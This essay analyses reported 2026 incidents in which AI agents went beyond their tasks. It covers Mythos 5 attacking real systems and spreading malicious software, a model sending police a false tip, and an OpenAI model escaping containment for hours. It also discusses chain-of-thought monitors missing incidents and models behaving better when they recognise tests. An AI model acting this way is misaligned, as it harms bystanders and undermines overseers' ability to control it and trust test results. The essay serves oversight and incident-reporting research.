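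These replays are the most direct evidence so far on whether an agent will stop once it has reason to think it is hurting people. Mythos 5 could apparently recognize the harm when asked about it, but it often attacked anyway. Optimists sometimes say that a really intelligent system would understand that its instructions don't license serious harm, but that understanding may not be enough to stop it.

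Anthropic had already found similar cases in its own testing. In September it published an assessment of four incidents in which a configuration error connected models to the real internet during hacking exercises. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

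Another model, which Anthropic was using for internal research, did stop when it realized its targets were real. That may have been luck, because in most reruns it continued the attack. Anthropic blames both failures on biased reasoning, meaning the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It blames the Mythos 5 incident on recklessness as well. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

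The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were milder but more varied. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server with a security flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a paywall or access control, and worked around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Fortune reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, which was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems.

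OpenAI's most important incident began on 20 September, when an internal research model in a restricted environment found a gap in the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned the training run that had produced the model involved.

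The model did nothing very harmful with its access. But a more dangerous model would have had the same two and a half hours, enough to write more than a million tokens at the speed estimated for the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. A failure like this makes the central halt system that OpenAI described in November, with its 35-second limit, look more necessary.

### Did these agents go rogue?

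Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026) that "rogue" is the wrong word because only humans go rogue. Software with a fixed objective and no stated limits will try every available way of reaching the objective, and computer scientists have known this for decades. He objects to headlines about rogue AI because they suggest that the companies could have done little about it.

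Hiltzik agrees that the humans are at fault and quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames them for failing to engineer "safe testing conditions". For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that would have prevented the break-in.

The details of several incidents support this view. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. AISI had set up its challenge incorrectly, leaving it with no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reports that AISI thinks this pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so better instructions would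 probably have prevented that incident.

They might not have prevented the others. Mythos 5 kept attacking even though it had been told, in effect, that its target was a bystander. OpenAI's research model was in a restricted environment, so nobody could have thought it had permission to contact an outside chatbot. Anthropic has also collected test cases in which a model acts on a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. These cases are harder to describe as pursuit of a badly specified objective.

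Desai is right that "rogue" is the wrong word for these agents. A rogue agent pursues seriously harmful ends, whereas these agents mostly pursued trivial ends by harmful means, so "misaligned" describes them better. He is also right that companies are responsible for what their agents do, but that doesn't make the agents less dangerous. If a company's careless instructions led an agent to cause a catastrophe, the catastrophe would be just as bad even though the company deserved the blame.

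People also give one another incomplete instructions all the time. A manager who tells an employee to get a document by Friday doesn't add that burglary is forbidden, because nearly all employees already know that and care about it. The incidents suggest that some AI agents can't yet be trusted to fill in such gaps, and nobody can write instructions that anticipate every harmful shortcut.

The AI agents were unlike Aum Shinrikyo or RISE. They had no terrible aim, didn't hide what they were doing and usually kept to the task, yet ordinary circumstances were enough to make them attack strangers. A few months of incidents are already better evidence of whether agents will act against people's wishes than the whole history of omnicidal humans. They are much weaker evidence of whether an agent could defeat a world that was trying to stop it.

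### Unwilling or unable?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that these models are unlikely to cause a disaster because they probably lack strong hidden capabilities, their known misalignment should do little harm, and severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The report relies partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, which it says makes unnoticed misalignment less likely in the new ones. Like the argument from rogue humans, this is an argument from a clean record, but earlier Anthropic models are a much closer reference class than humans are.

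In October, METR, an American research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models available in July was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

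METR's review was fairly lightweight. METR worked only from an internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed during the company's review. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A deeper investigation might have changed their view in either direction.

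How well an AI model's clean record predicts later behaviour depends on why the record is clean. Suppose there are two models, one that would never try to seize power and one that would try as soon as it had an even chance of succeeding. As long as neither has had such a chance, both have perfect records, and another billion hours of good behaviour would not help us tell them apart. If a model's record is clean because the model couldn't do serious harm, we learn very little from it about a successor that could.

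The failures of AI agents so far, like those of rogue humans, came from the least capable members of the group, while the forecast concerns more capable ones. Two college students in Chicago failed to wipe out humanity, but that is hardly any evidence about what a team of experienced scientists with the same aim could have done.

AI capabilities are also rising much faster than human ones ever have. In its progress report for June, METR (2026) found that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's own report lists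 as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. So if agents seem safe because they are weak, that has to be checked again with each new model.

The record of weak agents still has some value, because small misdeeds don't require great ability. If a model lies to a software maintainer or ignores a restriction, that is some evidence of how it might behave with more power, just as an employee's theft from petty cash is evidence of how safe the main account would be with them. Good behaviour in such situations should count too, and newer models look better on this measure. In Anthropic's recreation of one kind of incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

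It isn't clear what caused the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they were more aware of being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its good test results don't show how it will behave outside of tests.

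Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might have behaved better in the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such actions as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification for acting against real targets.

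### What a usable base rate would need

The companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents, according to an Axios report that Desai cites. That number is almost useless unless we also know how many agents were running, for how long, and how bad the incidents were. The published figures that do include a total to divide by give very different rates.

| Where researchers looked | Runs | Runs with serious unauthorized action | Rate |
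|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| AISI's challenge, other models | 79 | 1 | 1 in 79 |
| Anthropic's first search, hacking tests with possible internet access | 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search, transcripts of all kinds | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The rates are calculated from AISI's and Anthropic's counts, which may define a serious action differently. But most of the wide range comes from which runs were counted. In nearly all of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no opportunity to attack anybody, whereas AISI's challenge combined internet access, disabled safeguards and a task with no apparent solution. Neither rate applies to an agent doing somebody's accounts or to one running a network for an army.

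Runs are also a poor unit, because some last seconds and others last days. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work. A smaller unit can make misbehaviour look negligible. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes monitoring that found an earlier model, Mythos Preview, getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its completions (single responses). If each completion carried an independent risk of 0.01 percent, about one in ten jobs of 1,000 completions would include such an episode.

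Agent-hours would be a better denominator, with separate totals for agents that had internet access, money or authority over important systems. Each model's hours would also have to be counted separately, because copies of a model share any flaw in its training.

The numerator, the number of known incidents, is unreliable too, because people find only what they look for. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included an incident from January. One of OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. After its own incident, AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts for behaviour it might have missed. If companies search harder every month, the number of known incidents could rise even as agents become safer.

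Automated searches can also miss the worst cases. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. A usable base rate would therefore need an estimate of how many incidents go undetected. Researchers could, for instance, plant known examples among the transcripts and count how many the monitors find.

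Finally, the incidents need a common scale of severity. METR's June report plots them by deceptiveness and by overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted. Also measuring the harm done or narrowly avoided would make the data more like the terrorism databases, which record deaths. Researchers could then see whether severe incidents are becoming more common relative to mild ones. They should be wary of extrapolating from the data to the end of civilization, for the same reasons that this is unreliable for terrorism.

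### Could the new reporting laws supply the data?

Three American states have passed laws that could help. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

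The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an incident. Under California's law as enacted in 2025, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape oversight also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the incidents described above, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its four, so developers may not have had to report most of them. Like a terrorism database that left out every attack without a fatality, a register that recorded only disasters would omit the much larger number of lesser events that could warn of them.

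Coverage is also incomplete. OpenAI's framework for complying with California's law applies to models it has released but only in some cases to models it uses internally, and the September incident involved an internal model. Most rogue copies of open models would run on computers the developer doesn't own. California will publish its reports only as anonymous summaries, so it will be hard to match incidents to models or to hours of use.

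For now, voluntary disclosure is the better source. Nearly everything known about the 2026 incidents comes from reports that AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish, and Anthropic says it is setting clear criteria for what it will report and when. But a company can change its criteria or stop reporting, and the most open company will appear to have the most dangerous models. An outside group could apply one standard to every company. METR tried something close to this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

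The Illinois audits could eventually do the same with legal force, if auditors check how many hours agents ran, what they had access to and what share of the transcripts anyone examined. But the first audits are more than a year away and developers replace their models within months, so most people would have moved to a newer model before an auditor could calculate a reliable rate for the old one.
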